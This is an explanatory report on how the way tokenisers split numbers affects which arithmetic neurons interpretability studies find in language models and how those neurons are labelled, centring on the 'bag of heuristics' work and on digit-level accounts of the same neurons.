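# How number tokenisation affects what arithmetic neurons in language models appear to compute

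## How language models split numbers, and what an arithmetic neuron is

Large language models can complete many sums, such as 347 + 231 =, without a calculator. To find out how, researchers look for the parts of the network that the answer depends on. Several teams have reported single neurons that become active on arithmetic problems and make the right answer more likely. For example, one neuron may respond when the result is between 150 and 180, and a group of neurons may affect only the tens digit. These neurons seem to be parts of a mechanism for adding or subtracting.

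Whether that description fits depends partly on the tokeniser, a separate program that cuts everything the model reads and writes into units of text called tokens. The model takes in numbers as these tokens rather than as quantities. Tokenisers cut numbers in different ways, which affects which neurons a search finds and what those neurons have to do. A neuron that becomes active on addition prompts may track addition, or it may track the number tokens in the prompt and the answer.

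### Three ways of cutting a number

A tokeniser splits text into tokens, which are strings from a fixed list called its vocabulary. For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a vector learned in training. The model then writes its answer one token at a time. Each pass through the network gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, and one is chosen and added to the text before the next pass. Nothing in this procedure specifies that 347 comes right after 346. Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu point out in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) that models learn the embedding of a number token independently of the value it stands for, and learn its meaning only indirectly, from the text around it.

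Developers usually build the vocabulary with byte-pair encoding, an algorithm that starts from very short strings and repeatedly merges the pair that most often occurs side by side. On its own, the algorithm gives common numbers their own token and breaks up rare ones. Most developers therefore add a rule that first cuts the text at set places, which no token can cross. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi et al., 2025) compared fourteen widely used tokenisers and found that they differ in this rule. Some split every number into digits, some cut after every three digits, and some let the algorithm determine how numbers are split.

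Under single-digit tokenisation, every digit is its own token. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) uses the example 347 + 231 = 578. The model receives eight tokens (3, 4, 7, +, 2, 3, 1, =) and needs three passes to write the answer, one each for 5, 7 and 8. Under multi-digit tokenisation, each number up to some limit, often 999, is one token. The same prompt then has four tokens (347, +, 231, =), and the model must produce 578 in a single pass.

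Numbers above the limit still have to be split, and the resulting chunks depend on the direction. Left-to-right grouping takes three digits at a time from the first digit, so any shorter chunk comes last. Right-to-left grouping starts from the last digit, as people do when they put commas in a long number.

| Scheme | 347 + 231 = 578 | 1234567 |
|---|---|---|
| Single-digit tokenisation | 3 · 4 · 7 · + · 2 · 3 · 1 · = · 5 · 7 · 8 | 1 · 2 · 3 · 4 · 5 · 6 · 7 |
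| Multi-digit, left-to-right grouping | 347 · + · 231 · = · 578 | 123 · 456 · 7 |
| Multi-digit, right-to-left grouping | 347 · + · 231 · = · 578 | 1 · 234 · 567 |

Both kinds of grouping treat the three-digit sum alike, so an experiment that uses only numbers below 1,000 cannot show any effect of direction. They split the seven-digit number differently. With right-to-left grouping, the last token always holds the hundreds, tens and units, and the one before it always holds thousands. With left-to-right grouping, the place value of a token depends on how many digits follow it. The token 123 stands for 1,230,000 here, but would stand for 12,300,000 if the number had an eighth digit. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) gives stable place values as the reason for choosing right-to-left grouping. Hugging Face's *From Digits to Decisions* found that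 right-to-left grouping also tends to raise accuracy on addition.

A rule that splits numbers into groups of three sets only the maximum chunk size, and a tokeniser can use a chunk only if its vocabulary contains it. Altıntaş and colleagues give the example of "username12345", which the rule splits into 123 and 45. If 123 is not in the vocabulary, the model receives 1, 23 and 45. One tokeniser in *TokEval* (2026) had a rule for right-aligned groups of three, but after training with Unigram instead of byte-pair encoding, the only numbers in its vocabulary were the ten single digits, so classifying it by its rule alone would have been wrong.

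GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had no special rule for the length of number tokens, so it split numbers irregularly. According to *Integer tokenization is now much less insane* (2024), 2249 became 2 and 249, 2250 became 22 and 50, and 2251 became 225 and 1. The years from about 1930 to 2020, which are common numbers in text, each had their own token, according to *Right to Left Integer Tokenization* (2024). Some numbers below 1,000 also lacked their own token. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used 819 single-token numbers between 0 and 999 for GPT-2, and all 1,000 for Llama 3. The numbers without their own token are the rarer ones, so a researcher who tests GPT-2 on single-token numbers unintentionally selects frequent ones.

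### Which models use which scheme

Baeumel and colleagues classified models by searching public tokeniser files for the largest integer with its own token. They found multi-digit tokens in GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1, and only single-digit tokens in Llama 2, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and Phi-3. This test is coarse because it puts GPT-2, with its 819 tokens, in the same class as Llama 3, with its complete set. Of the two, only Llama 3 represents every three-digit sum in the same four-token form.

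Newer model families also differ in how they split numbers. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) finds that Qwen3 still splits numbers mostly into single characters, while Olmo 3 splits them mainly into groups of three. Among models released in 2026, Arcee Trinity Large groups digits from right to left, and the Japanese model LLM-jp-4 splits numbers into individual digits, according to the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026).

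The evidence on how Anthropic's Claude models split numbers is indirect. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) used a token-counting service on a forty-digit number and found that the count rose at the first, fourth, seventh digit and so on, identically on five Claude models. That pattern fits three digits per token, but it doesn't show whether the grouping starts from the left or the right, because a fourth digit requires a second token either way. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes a reverse-engineered Claude tokeniser with the same one-to-three-digit groups as OpenAI's GPT-4o, which groups from the left. This makes it somewhat less likely that Claude groups from the right, a rumour Hugging Face had passed on earlier.

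| Model family | Scheme | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Multi-digit, irregular | Baeumel and colleagues; Fu and colleagues |
| GPT-J, Pythia | Multi-digit | Baeumel and colleagues |
| Llama 3 | Multi-digit, left-to-right grouping | Baeumel and colleagues; *Integer tokenization is now much less insane* |
| OLMo 2, Phi-4, DeepSeek-R1 | Multi-digit | Baeumel and colleagues |
| Olmo 3 | Multi-digit, mainly groups of three | *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* |
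| GPT-4o | Multi-digit, left-to-right grouping | *TokEval* |
| Claude (five models, 2026) | Multi-digit, probably left-to-right grouping | *Watermark Claims Under Test*; *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* |
| Arcee Trinity Large (2026) | Multi-digit, right-to-left grouping | Sirovatka and colleagues |
| Llama 2, Mistral, Phi-3, Gemma to Gemma 3, Qwen to Qwen 2.5 | Single-digit | Baeumel and colleagues |
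| Qwen3 | Single-digit | Altıntaş and colleagues |
| LLM-jp-4 (2026) | Single-digit | *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* |

Models in the same family can split numbers differently. Llama changed from single-digit to multi-digit tokens between versions 2 and 3, and Phi did the same between versions 3 and 4. Papers seldom specify which method a model uses. Baeumel and colleagues reviewed 120 conference papers on numerical reasoning from 2024 and 2025 and found that only 11 mentioned it. Another 83 compared models that use single-digit tokens with models that use multi-digit tokens, without noting the difference.

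### Neurons, and the tools for finding them

All the models discussed so far are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector for each token position and updates it layer by layer. Attention heads copy information from one position to another. Feed-forward layers, or MLPs (short for multi-layer perceptrons), then work on each position separately and add their output to the vector there. An MLP neuron is one hidden unit of such a layer. Following Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, and leaving out constant terms, one can write the output of the layer as a sum over its neurons:

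$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{out}} = \sum_{n} a_n \mathbf{v}_n$$

Here $a_n$ is the activation of neuron $n$, a single number that changes with the prompt, and $\mathbf{v}_n$ is the neuron's output direction, a vector fixed by training. A neuron can therefore only add more or less of one vector.

At the end of the network, the model takes the dot product of the final vector with a vector $\mathbf{u}_t$ for each token $t$ in the vocabulary. The result is that token's score, or logit. If we ignore later layers and rescaling, neuron $n$ changes the logit of token $t$ by $a_n(\mathbf{v}_n \cdot \mathbf{u}_t)$. The tokeniser determines which numbers have their own vector $\mathbf{u}_t$. Llama 3 has one for 578, so a neuron can favour 578 along with its neighbours. Qwen has no vector for 578, so a neuron there can favour individual digits such as 5, 7 or 8.

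In this report, an arithmetic neuron is an MLP neuron that researchers have reported to causally affect arithmetic answers, not just to be active during arithmetic. Most of the research measures neurons at the answer position, the last token before the answer, which is usually "=". Some arithmetic neurons are labelled with a simple rule, such as the range 150 to 180 mentioned above, and are called heuristic neurons, after the "bag of heuristics" that Nikankin and colleagues proposed. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) instead reported digit-position circuits, groups of neurons that are each tied to one place value of the result, and found them under both single-digit and multi-digit tokenisation.

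The evidence for all these labels comes from a handful of methods.

Activation patching measures an activation's causal effect by replacing it with its value from another run. Nikankin and colleagues gave the model "226 – 68 =", whose answer is 158, and inserted activations saved from "21 + 17 =", whose answer is 38. If the swap makes 38 more probable and 158 less probable, the patched component carries information that the answer depends on.

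Mean ablation replaces a neuron's activation with its average over many prompts. The neuron still adds its average amount, but that amount no longer depends on the prompt.

Faithfulness is the share of a model's behaviour that survives when only the chosen components are left intact. Nikankin and colleagues mean-ablate everything outside a chosen set $c$ and take the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit, a quantity they call $NL$. With $M$ for the whole model and $\emptyset$ for a model with every component ablated, the formula is

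$$F(c) = \frac{NL(c) - NL(\emptyset)}{NL(M) - NL(\emptyset)}$$

Suppose the correct answer's logit is 0.4 of the top logit with everything ablated, 0.94 with only the chosen neurons intact, and 1 in the full model. Faithfulness is then (0.94 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.9. A high value means that the chosen neurons suffice for these prompts, but it doesn't show what each neuron responds to.

The logit lens projects an internal vector onto the vocabulary to give each token a score. Applied to a neuron's output direction $\mathbf{v}_n$, it ranks the tokens by how strongly the neuron promotes them. The ranking can include only tokens in the model's vocabulary, so a label such as "promotes numbers near 160" is possible only in models that have tokens for those numbers.

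A probe is a small classifier trained to read a quantity from a model's activations. Nikankin and colleagues trained probes with 1,000 classes, one for each possible answer token, while Baeumel and colleagues' 2026 experiment used a separate ten-class probe for each digit of the result. A successful probe shows that the information can be read from the activations, but the model may not use it. Baeumel and colleagues also caution that a failed probe does not prove the information is absent.

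### What a neuron could be tracking

Here, a confound is a property of the prompts or training text that changes along with the operation and could produce the same measurement without it. Fu and colleagues give an example from embeddings rather than neurons. Number embeddings contain repeating patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10, which many researchers had taken as a sign that models learn arithmetic on remainders. Fu and colleagues ran the same analysis on counts of how often each number token occurs in the training text, and found the same periods without using a model.

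Fu and colleagues separated the two with another test. They trained probes to recover a number's remainder after division by 10, and scored them on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Probes on a transformer's embeddings scored 85, while probes on the counts stayed at chance. So the embeddings did contain something more than frequency, but the repeating pattern was not evidence of it. Below, "digit-token statistics" means regularities of this sort, in which digits or number tokens occur and how often, whatever operation the prompt asks for.

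On a single prompt such as 347 + 231 =, an active neuron could be tracking any of three things:

- **The operand tokens.** The neuron responds to 347, or to first operands of roughly that size, or to a 7 in the units place. It would be just as active on 347 – 231 =.
- **The answer token.** The neuron responds when 578, or some set of tokens that includes 578, is about to come next. The prompts 600 – 22 = and 289 × 2 = would serve equally well, and so might a sentence that ends in a page number.
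- **The operation.** The activation depends on how the prompt combines the operands, for example on whether the units digits produce a carry (7 + 1 does not). It should follow that relation across many different operands, and change when a minus sign replaces the plus.

A neuron that fires at every plus sign, whatever the numbers, does not meet the last description because it just tracks another token. Mixtures are also possible, such as a neuron that responds to 347 only in addition prompts.

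Changing one operand or the operator in an ordinary prompt also changes the answer, because the operands and operator determine it. In "347 + 231 =", replacing the plus sign with a minus sign changes the answer from 578 to 116, and replacing 347 with 348 changes it to 579. Keeping both the answer and the plus sign requires changing both operands, as in 346 + 232. The patching pair from Nikankin and colleagues, "226 – 68 =" and "21 + 17 =", differs in operands, operator and answer. A large effect from that pair shows that a neuron matters, but it is consistent with any of the three explanations.

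Drawing many random prompts does not remove the problem. If a researcher picks evenly from all pairs of non-negative numbers whose sum is at most 999, the first operand and the sum have a correlation of about 0.5. A neuron that responds only to large first operands will therefore be more active, on average, when the sum is large, and a plot of its activation against the sum will show a trend.

Which of these mix-ups is most likely depends on the tokeniser. With multi-digit tokens, all 579 ordered pairs of non-negative numbers that add up to 578 have the same answer token, so a neuron that promotes this token can appear to compute the sum. With single-digit tokens, the first answer token for 347 + 231 is 5, as it is for every other sum from 500 to 599. The token 3 also appears in both operands, as the hundreds digit of 347 and the tens digit of 231, and a neuron that is active on this prompt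 could be responding to either.

The number of tokens can also indicate a number's size. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) counted tokens on either side of 10 and 100 in five model families. In Llama 3, the numbers 9, 10, 99 and 100 each take one token. In Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, 100 takes one more token than 99, and Mistral and Phi also put a leading-space token before the number. A neuron in one of these four families that separates two-digit from three-digit numbers may be sensitive to size or only to the number of tokens.

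## How multi-digit tokens shape the search for arithmetic neurons and their labels

Labels such as "result between 150 and 180" come from a study that Nikankin and colleagues presented in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They asked whether language models do arithmetic with a general algorithm or from memory, and concluded that models do neither. On their account, models use a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each follow a simple rule and slightly raise the logits of the answers that fit it. On "226 – 68 =", one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, another because the first operand is even, and together they give 158 the highest logit. Other researchers have since reused these labels.

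All four models in the study use multi-digit tokens. This affected which prompts the team could use, how they scored neurons, and what the labels mean.

### Finding the neurons

Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, with no extra training on arithmetic. Every prompt had four tokens: an operand, an operator, a second operand and "=". Operands ran from 0 to 300, and division rounded down, so 45 ÷ 4 is 11. They used 100 prompts per operator to find the important components and another 100 to evaluate them.

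They scored components by activation patching, with a random second prompt as the source of the inserted activation. The score combines the changes in the probabilities of the original answer, $r$, and the second prompt's answer, $r'$:

$$E(r, r') = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P^*(r')}{P(r')} + \frac{P(r)}{P^*(r)}\right) - 1$$

Here $P$ is the probability before patching and $P^*$ the probability after it. The score rises if the patch makes $r'$ more likely or $r$ less likely. If nothing changes, both fractions are 1 and the score is 0. Because the score uses ratios, a small change in a low probability can dominate it. Suppose an activation from "21 + 17 =" raises the probability of 38 from 0.001 to 0.003 and lowers that of 158 from 0.9 to 0.75. The score is ½(3 + 1.2) − 1 = 1.1, and 1.0 of that comes from 38, which still has a probability of only 0.003. In practice this may matter little, because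 the team found the same top components when they used logits instead.

The score treats each answer as one token. If each digit were a separate token, a score based on the first answer token could not distinguish 158 from 120, because both start with 1.

In Llama 3 8B, most MLPs but only a few attention heads had an effect. The model uses three of these heads for all four operators. One copies information to the answer position from the first operand, one from the operator, and one from the second operand. Blocking earlier heads from moving information into those source positions left the circuit working as well as before, so each of the three heads carries information about a single token. A probe at the answer position could read the answer with high accuracy only from layer 16 of 32 onwards. These findings suggest that the MLPs in the second half of the network combine the operands.

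The team then patched single neurons in those layers and found that few had a large effect. Faithfulness stayed high when they kept the 200 highest-scoring neurons in each layer, about 1.5% of the total, and mean-ablated the others. This gives 3,200 neurons per operator over 16 layers. The team analysed each operator separately because the operators' neuron sets overlapped only partly.

### What the prompt filters leave out

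The team dropped every prompt with an operand or answer that needed more than one token, which limited numbers to 1,000 for the Llama models and 520 for GPT-J and Pythia. GPT-J uses the GPT-2 tokeniser, which gives every integer up to 521 its own token but only some of the larger ones, according to *Integer tokenization is insane* (2023). The limit also depends on spacing. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) gives GPT-J's single-token range as 0 to 361 when a space comes before the number.

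How much the filter removes depends on the operator. There are 90,601 ordered pairs of operands from 0 to 300. No pair has a sum above 1,000, and only 3.6% have a sum above 520, so the filter removes few addition problems. But only about 6% of the pairs have a product of 1,000 or less. All of these have at least one operand of 31 or smaller, and about a tenth include a zero. The search for multiplication neurons therefore never includes a problem like 47 × 62, and a neuron that tracks small operands can look important on many of the remaining problems.

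For subtraction, the filter removes prompts with negative results, so the first operand is never smaller than the second. The size limit removes no division prompts, but their answers are unevenly distributed. Half of the legal prompts have the answer token 0, because the first operand is smaller than the second, and another quarter have the answer 1. Suppose a neuron raises the logit of 0 whenever the prompt contains a division sign. It would help on half of the division prompts without computing a quotient. Patching in its activation from an addition prompt could then show a large effect.

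For circuit discovery, Nikankin and colleagues also kept only prompts that the model answered correctly, to reduce noise. The table shows each model's accuracy before this filtering.

| Model | Single-token limit | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1,000 | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1,000 | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 520 | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
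| GPT-J | 520 | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

The filter removes few prompts in Llama 3 8B, but it removes 91% of subtraction prompts in GPT-J and 96% in Pythia. The subtraction neurons identified in these two models are therefore the ones that matter on a small and probably unusual set of problems, perhaps those with easy or familiar numbers. The two models' division accuracy is much higher, but always answering 0 would score 50%.

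Low accuracy also reflects how the prompt is worded. Kantamneni and Tegmark measured 80.5% accuracy for GPT-J on addition, using operands from 0 to 99 and a prompt with added instructions. A different prompt would therefore select a different set of problems, and perhaps lead to different neurons.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) later chose three Llama 3 models for *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* because their tokenisers give every integer from 0 to 999 a single token. They compared ordinary notation with Python code and word problems, and again kept only correct answers. Of 2,520 usable multiplication problems, the smallest model solved 528 in ordinary notation and 1,846 as code. They wanted 200 division prompts with different answers but found only about 96 distinct answers in ordinary notation, and advised caution with the division results.

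### From activations to labels

To see what a neuron responds to, Nikankin and colleagues plotted its activation at the answer position on a grid, with one operand on each axis. They looked through many of these grids and defined five types of heuristic.

| Type | The neuron responds when | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Range | An operand or the result lies in an interval | Lengths of 10, 30, 50 or 100 (2, 10 or 100 for division) |
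| Modulo | An operand or the result leaves a given remainder | Division by 2 to 9, 11, 13 or 15 |
| Pattern | An operand or the result matches a three-digit template | For example "1.2": hundreds digit 1, units digit 2 |
| Identical operands | Both operands are equal | None |
| Multi-result | The result is one of two to four unrelated numbers | Division only |

A pattern label is a template in which a dot stands for any digit and shorter numbers are padded with zeros, so 5 becomes 005. This format suits a vocabulary whose number tokens have at most three digits. The modulo type excludes the moduli 10 and 100 because templates already cover them. For example, "..4" matches every number that leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 10. Some labels therefore describe a number's value, and others its written form.

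An algorithm then compared every neuron with every label:

1. Record the neuron's activation on all prompts with the chosen operator.
2. If the label concerns the result, multiply each activation by the logit that the neuron's output direction gives to the correct answer token, according to the logit lens.
3. List the prompts that fit the label, and call their number $k$.
4. List the $k$ prompts with the highest values from the earlier steps.
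5. Divide the number of prompts on both lists by $k$. If the score is at least 0.6, the neuron gets the label.

With $F$ for the prompts that fit the label and $T$ for the neuron's top $k$ prompts, the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{|F \cap T|}{|F|}$$

A neuron can get several labels. There was no independent record of what each neuron does, so the team set the threshold by manually estimating how many false and missed matches different values would produce. The algorithm labelled 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operator. The team could not clearly identify the patterns of the rest.

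The multiplication in step 2 makes result labels depend on the vocabulary, because all pairs with the same sum share one answer token. A neuron could be equally active on all addition prompts and have an output direction that favours the tokens from 250 to 259. After step 2, its highest values would fall on prompts with those answers, so it would get a result label even though its activation does not depend on the operands. Patching would screen out a neuron whose activation never changes, but it could keep one that responds only to the plus sign. The evidence for a result label is stronger for the neuron labelled 150 to 180, because its activation grid shows that the activation itself is high for those results, which a high score alone would not establish.

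The fixed threshold is also easier to reach for broad labels. If a neuron is unrelated to a label, its expected score is the share of prompts that fit the label. About half of all sums are even, so an unrelated neuron scores about 0.5 on "result is even", and a slight bias towards even results is enough to reach 0.6. The same neuron would score about 0.01 on the template ".64". One of the example division neurons has the label "result between 0 and 100", which fits 99.7% of division prompts with these operands and so gives almost no information about the neuron.

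Naganna and colleagues reused the labels and the 0.6 threshold on neurons that ranked highly in all three of their formats. In Llama 3 8B, all 733 multiplication neurons got a label, but only 424 of the 768 division neurons did. The researchers grouped the labels into families, such as result ranges and operand patterns, and measured how far a neuron's families agreed between formats, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical sets. When they shuffled the labels among neurons, average agreement fell from 0.76 to 0.57 for multiplication and from 0.70 to 0.32 for addition. Multiplication neurons apparently have so many labels that even two unrelated neurons often match, so a multiplication label is weaker evidence of what a neuron does than an addition label.

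### Labels that fit both values and digits

Suppose a neuron responds when the result is between 200 and 299. Among results up to 999, these are exactly the numbers with 2 as their hundreds digit, so the range and the template "2.." fit the same prompts. The algorithm therefore produces identical lists and scores for both labels, and neither a different threshold nor more prompts of the same kind could separate them. Readers will probably take the range label to mean that the neuron estimates size, and the template to mean that it reads a digit.

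An interval such as 150 to 180 is more informative because no single template matches it. Even so, the tokens that a neuron promotes can point to digits. Nikankin and colleagues list the ten number tokens that each example neuron promotes most strongly:

| Operator | Labels include | Tokens promoted most strongly |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Result 240 to 270; result 250 to 300; template ".5." | 254, 255, 253, 256, 250, 257, 252, 251, 258, 259 |
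| Multiplication | Result 150 to 180; result is even | 170, 162, 171, 169, 17, 156, 160, 16, 785, 168 |
| Addition | Templates ".6." and ".64" | 164, 163, 464, 363, 63, 063, 364, 963, 263, 663 |
| Multiplication | Operands and result divisible by 13 | 585, 936, 546, 637, 975, 455, 910, 819, 715, 364 |

The neuron that promotes 250 to 259 fits both a response to size and a response to the first two digits, because these are ten consecutive numbers and also all the three-digit numbers that start with 25. Its four strongest tokens come from the middle of the range, which fits a response to size slightly better.

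The multiplication neuron with the range label 150 to 180 also promotes 16 and 17, which are about a tenth the size of the numbers in that range but start with the same digits. Nikankin and colleagues found a similar neuron in the first MLP that responds to numbers near 170 and to 17. Neither neuron's behaviour fits a response to size alone.

The digit reading is clearly right for the neuron that promotes 163, 464 and 963, because the values are far apart but every promoted token has 6 as its tens digit and ends in 3 or 4. The algorithm gave this neuron template labels, as intended. The promoted tokens also include both 63 and 063, which Llama 3 treats as separate tokens. They have the same value, but a model would rarely write 063 as the answer to a sum. It is more likely to occur inside a longer number, such as 123063.

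The neuron with the labels for 13 is the best evidence against a purely digit-based account. All ten of its tokens are multiples of 13, and no digit template could produce that list. The neuron could still have learned particular number tokens without any general rule for divisibility.

Remainder labels have a similar problem. "4 modulo 5" means that the result leaves a remainder of 4 after division by 5, so it ends in 4 or 9. Suppose a neuron responds only to results that end in 4, and the last digits of the results are evenly spread. Out of 1,000 prompts, 200 fit the label, so $k$ is 200. The neuron's top 200 contains the 100 prompts that end in 4, plus 100 from the other 900, to which it responds equally little. About one in nine of those, or 11, will end in 9 by chance. The score is

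$$\frac{100 + 11}{200} \approx 0.56$$

The neuron just misses the threshold. If it also responds weakly to every result that ends in 9, those prompts fill the rest of its top 200 and the score rises to 1. This response can be far weaker than its response to results that end in 4, because the algorithm uses only the rank order of the prompts. Even a weak response to about one in nine of the prompts that end in 9 is enough to raise the score to 0.6. The neuron would also score 1 on the template "..4", so it would get both labels and be counted as a modulo neuron.

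In multiplication, the neuron would not need to respond to a final 9 at all. If the operands' last digits are evenly spread, 12% of products end in 4 and only 4% end in 9, so a neuron that responds only to a final 4 scores about 0.76 and gets the label "4 modulo 5".

One published addition neuron may be an example of this. Its activation is labelled "2 modulo 5" for each operand, which covers numbers that end in 2 or 7. Nine of the ten tokens it promotes most strongly end in 2, and none end in 7. This suggests that the digit 2 has a special role, but it does not establish which operands activate the neuron, because the promoted tokens describe only its output.

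A neuron can respond to individual digits even when the model reads a multi-digit number as a single token. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, trained probes on the internal vectors of Llama 3 8B, which reads 347 as one token. Each probe placed one digit on a circle with ten positions. Together, the probes recovered every digit of a number 91% of the time, while a similar probe for the whole value succeeded less than 1% of the time. They then edited the vectors to shift one digit by 5 and asked the model to complete sums such as "375 + 0 =". The output changed exactly as intended in 10% to 15% of cases, compared with less than 1% for an intervention on the whole value. So the model represents the digits and makes some use of them, although it may represent numbers in other ways too. Baeumel and colleagues go further and suggest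 that heuristic neurons may partly be fragments of digit-position circuits.

Kantamneni and Tegmark offer another reading, in which the neurons follow waves. They modelled the input to each important neuron in GPT-J, before the layer's activation function, as

$$N(a,b) = \sum_{t \in \{a,\, b,\, a+b\}} \left[ c_t\, t + \sum_{T \in \{2,5,10,100\}} c_{T,t} \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi}{T}(t - d_{T,t})\right) \right]$$

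Here $a$ and $b$ are the operands, $T$ is the period of a wave, and the $c$ and $d$ terms are fitted separately for each neuron. When the researchers kept the 4,587 most important neurons, about 1% of the total, and mean-ablated the rest, GPT-J still solved 80% of the prompts. Replacing these neurons' inputs with the fitted ones preserved about 75% of the performance with the real inputs.

Many of the heuristic labels also fit this formula. A wave with period 5 that peaks when the sum is 4 also peaks at 9, 14 and 19, so it matches "4 modulo 5". A wave with period 100 that peaks near 55 looks much like the template ".5.". The formula has no wave with period 13, so it would not easily explain the Llama 3 multiplication neuron with the labels for 13. The heuristic labels cover more kinds of behaviour, but the wave model predicts more exactly how strongly a neuron responds to each prompt.

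### What happens when the neurons are removed

The best evidence for the heuristic reading comes from two experiments in which Nikankin and colleagues set the activations of labelled neurons to zero.

In one experiment, researchers removed all the neurons with a given label, then tested the model on 100 prompts that fit the label and 100 that did not, all of which it had previously answered correctly. Accuracy on the fitting prompts fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, and it fell less on the others. The researchers suggest that accuracy did not fall further because some neurons stay inactive on prompts that fit their label, and because several heuristics promote the right answer on every prompt, so the others still do so after one is removed.

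In the other experiment, the researchers started from a prompt and identified the labels that fit its operands and result. They then removed either the neurons that best matched those labels or the same number of random neurons whose labels did not fit. Accuracy fell much more when they removed the matching neurons. They repeated the test on versions of Pythia saved during training, from 23,000 steps onwards. In every version, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

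Removing neurons whose labels fit the prompt does more damage than removing others, which would not happen if the labels were arbitrary and the neurons mattered equally for all arithmetic. The labels therefore help predict which prompts a neuron matters for.

Knockouts cannot distinguish between labels that cover the same prompts. Removing the "200 to 299" neurons is the same experiment as removing the "hundreds digit is 2" neurons. Knockouts also cannot separate the result of the operation from the answer token, because the model had answered all of these prompts correctly and the two always matched. Removing a neuron that only helps to write 254, after other neurons have worked out the sum, would also reduce accuracy on prompts with that answer.

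Some neurons in these layers must do more than that, because the attention heads bring in the operands separately and the answer becomes readable only after the middle MLPs have processed them. Since 200 neurons per layer are enough for high faithfulness, much of the combining probably happens among those neurons, but the knockouts do not show which ones. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that MLPs in layers 14 to 18 mostly build a representation of the sum from the operands, while those in layers 19 to 27 mostly read it and raise the logit of the answer. If Llama 3 works similarly, its late neurons, such as the last-layer neuron that promotes 250 to 259, are the most likely to track the answer token.

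The heuristic account explains the model's mistakes less well. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that Llama 3 8B answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong, suspecting that the failed prompts had too few neurons whose labels fit them. The failed prompts had more such neurons on average, but those neurons promoted the right answer slightly less strongly. The labels that fit a prompt are therefore a poor guide to whether the model will solve it.

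It is also unclear how far the labels extend beyond models with multi-digit tokens. Nikankin and colleagues point out that written arithmetic methods depend on separating numbers into digits, and that the same analysis might reach different conclusions for single-digit models. Kantamneni and Tegmark similarly note that Gemma 2 9B must have some extra way to combine the digits of each operand. Baeumel and colleagues recommend that any claim about how a model represents a structured output, such as a number, state which output tokens the model learned to predict.

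## How the answer token sets what a neuron must compute

Baeumel and colleagues base that recommendation on how language models learn. Training reduces the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Each pass through the network therefore has a loss for exactly one token. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, the team argues that tokenisation, usually treated as a way of preparing the input, also defines the task, because it determines how much of the answer a model has to work out in a single pass.

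For 347 + 231 = 578, the loss under multi-digit tokenisation is

$$-\log P(578)$$

and under single-digit tokenisation it is

$$-\log P(5) - \log P(7 \mid 5) - \log P(8 \mid 5, 7)$$

A model that writes the sum 578 as one token has to determine all three digits in one forward pass. In its first pass, a model that writes 5, 7 and 8 as separate tokens needs only the 5, which is the sum of the hundreds digits plus any carry from the tens. It can compute the 7 and the 8 in later passes, when the digits it has already written are part of the input.

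A random guess among the valid number tokens is right 1 time in 1,000 per pass with multi-digit tokens and 1 time in 10 with single-digit tokens. The chance of getting a whole three-digit answer right is 1 in 1,000 either way, because single-digit tokens require three correct guesses in a row. However, if the correct answer is 578 and a multi-digit model gives it a probability of 1% and puts the rest on one wrong answer, the loss is the same whether that wrong answer is 579, which has two correct digits, or 123, which has none. With single-digit tokens, each digit has its own loss, so the model gets feedback on each one and can improve at one digit while it still gets the others wrong.

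Baeumel and colleagues derive from this what they call the minimal computation hypothesis: a model computes what its next output token requires, and training does not directly push it to compute more. If so, probes at the "=" sign should find only the first answer digit in a model that outputs one digit at a time, and all three digits in a model that outputs the whole number as one token.

The loss on later tokens also indirectly affects what a model computes earlier. When the model writes the 7, its attention heads can read vectors that it computed at "=", so training can adjust those vectors to help with the 7. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) measured this effect by training some models so that the loss on later tokens could not adjust earlier computations. On multiplication with one token per digit, a normally trained model solved 99% of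 problems with a four-digit and an eight-digit number, compared with 26% for a model trained with this restriction. Training can therefore lead a model to prepare later digits early, though the effect was slight in a small GPT-2 model on ordinary text.

### Separating the input from the output

Pretrained models use the same tokeniser for reading and writing, so comparing Llama 3 with Gemma cannot show whether input or output tokenisation causes the difference. Baeumel and colleagues therefore trained small transformers from scratch on three-digit addition and varied input and output tokenisation separately. For example, one kind of model read the tokens 3, 4, 7, +, 2, 3, 1, = and had to answer with the single token 578.

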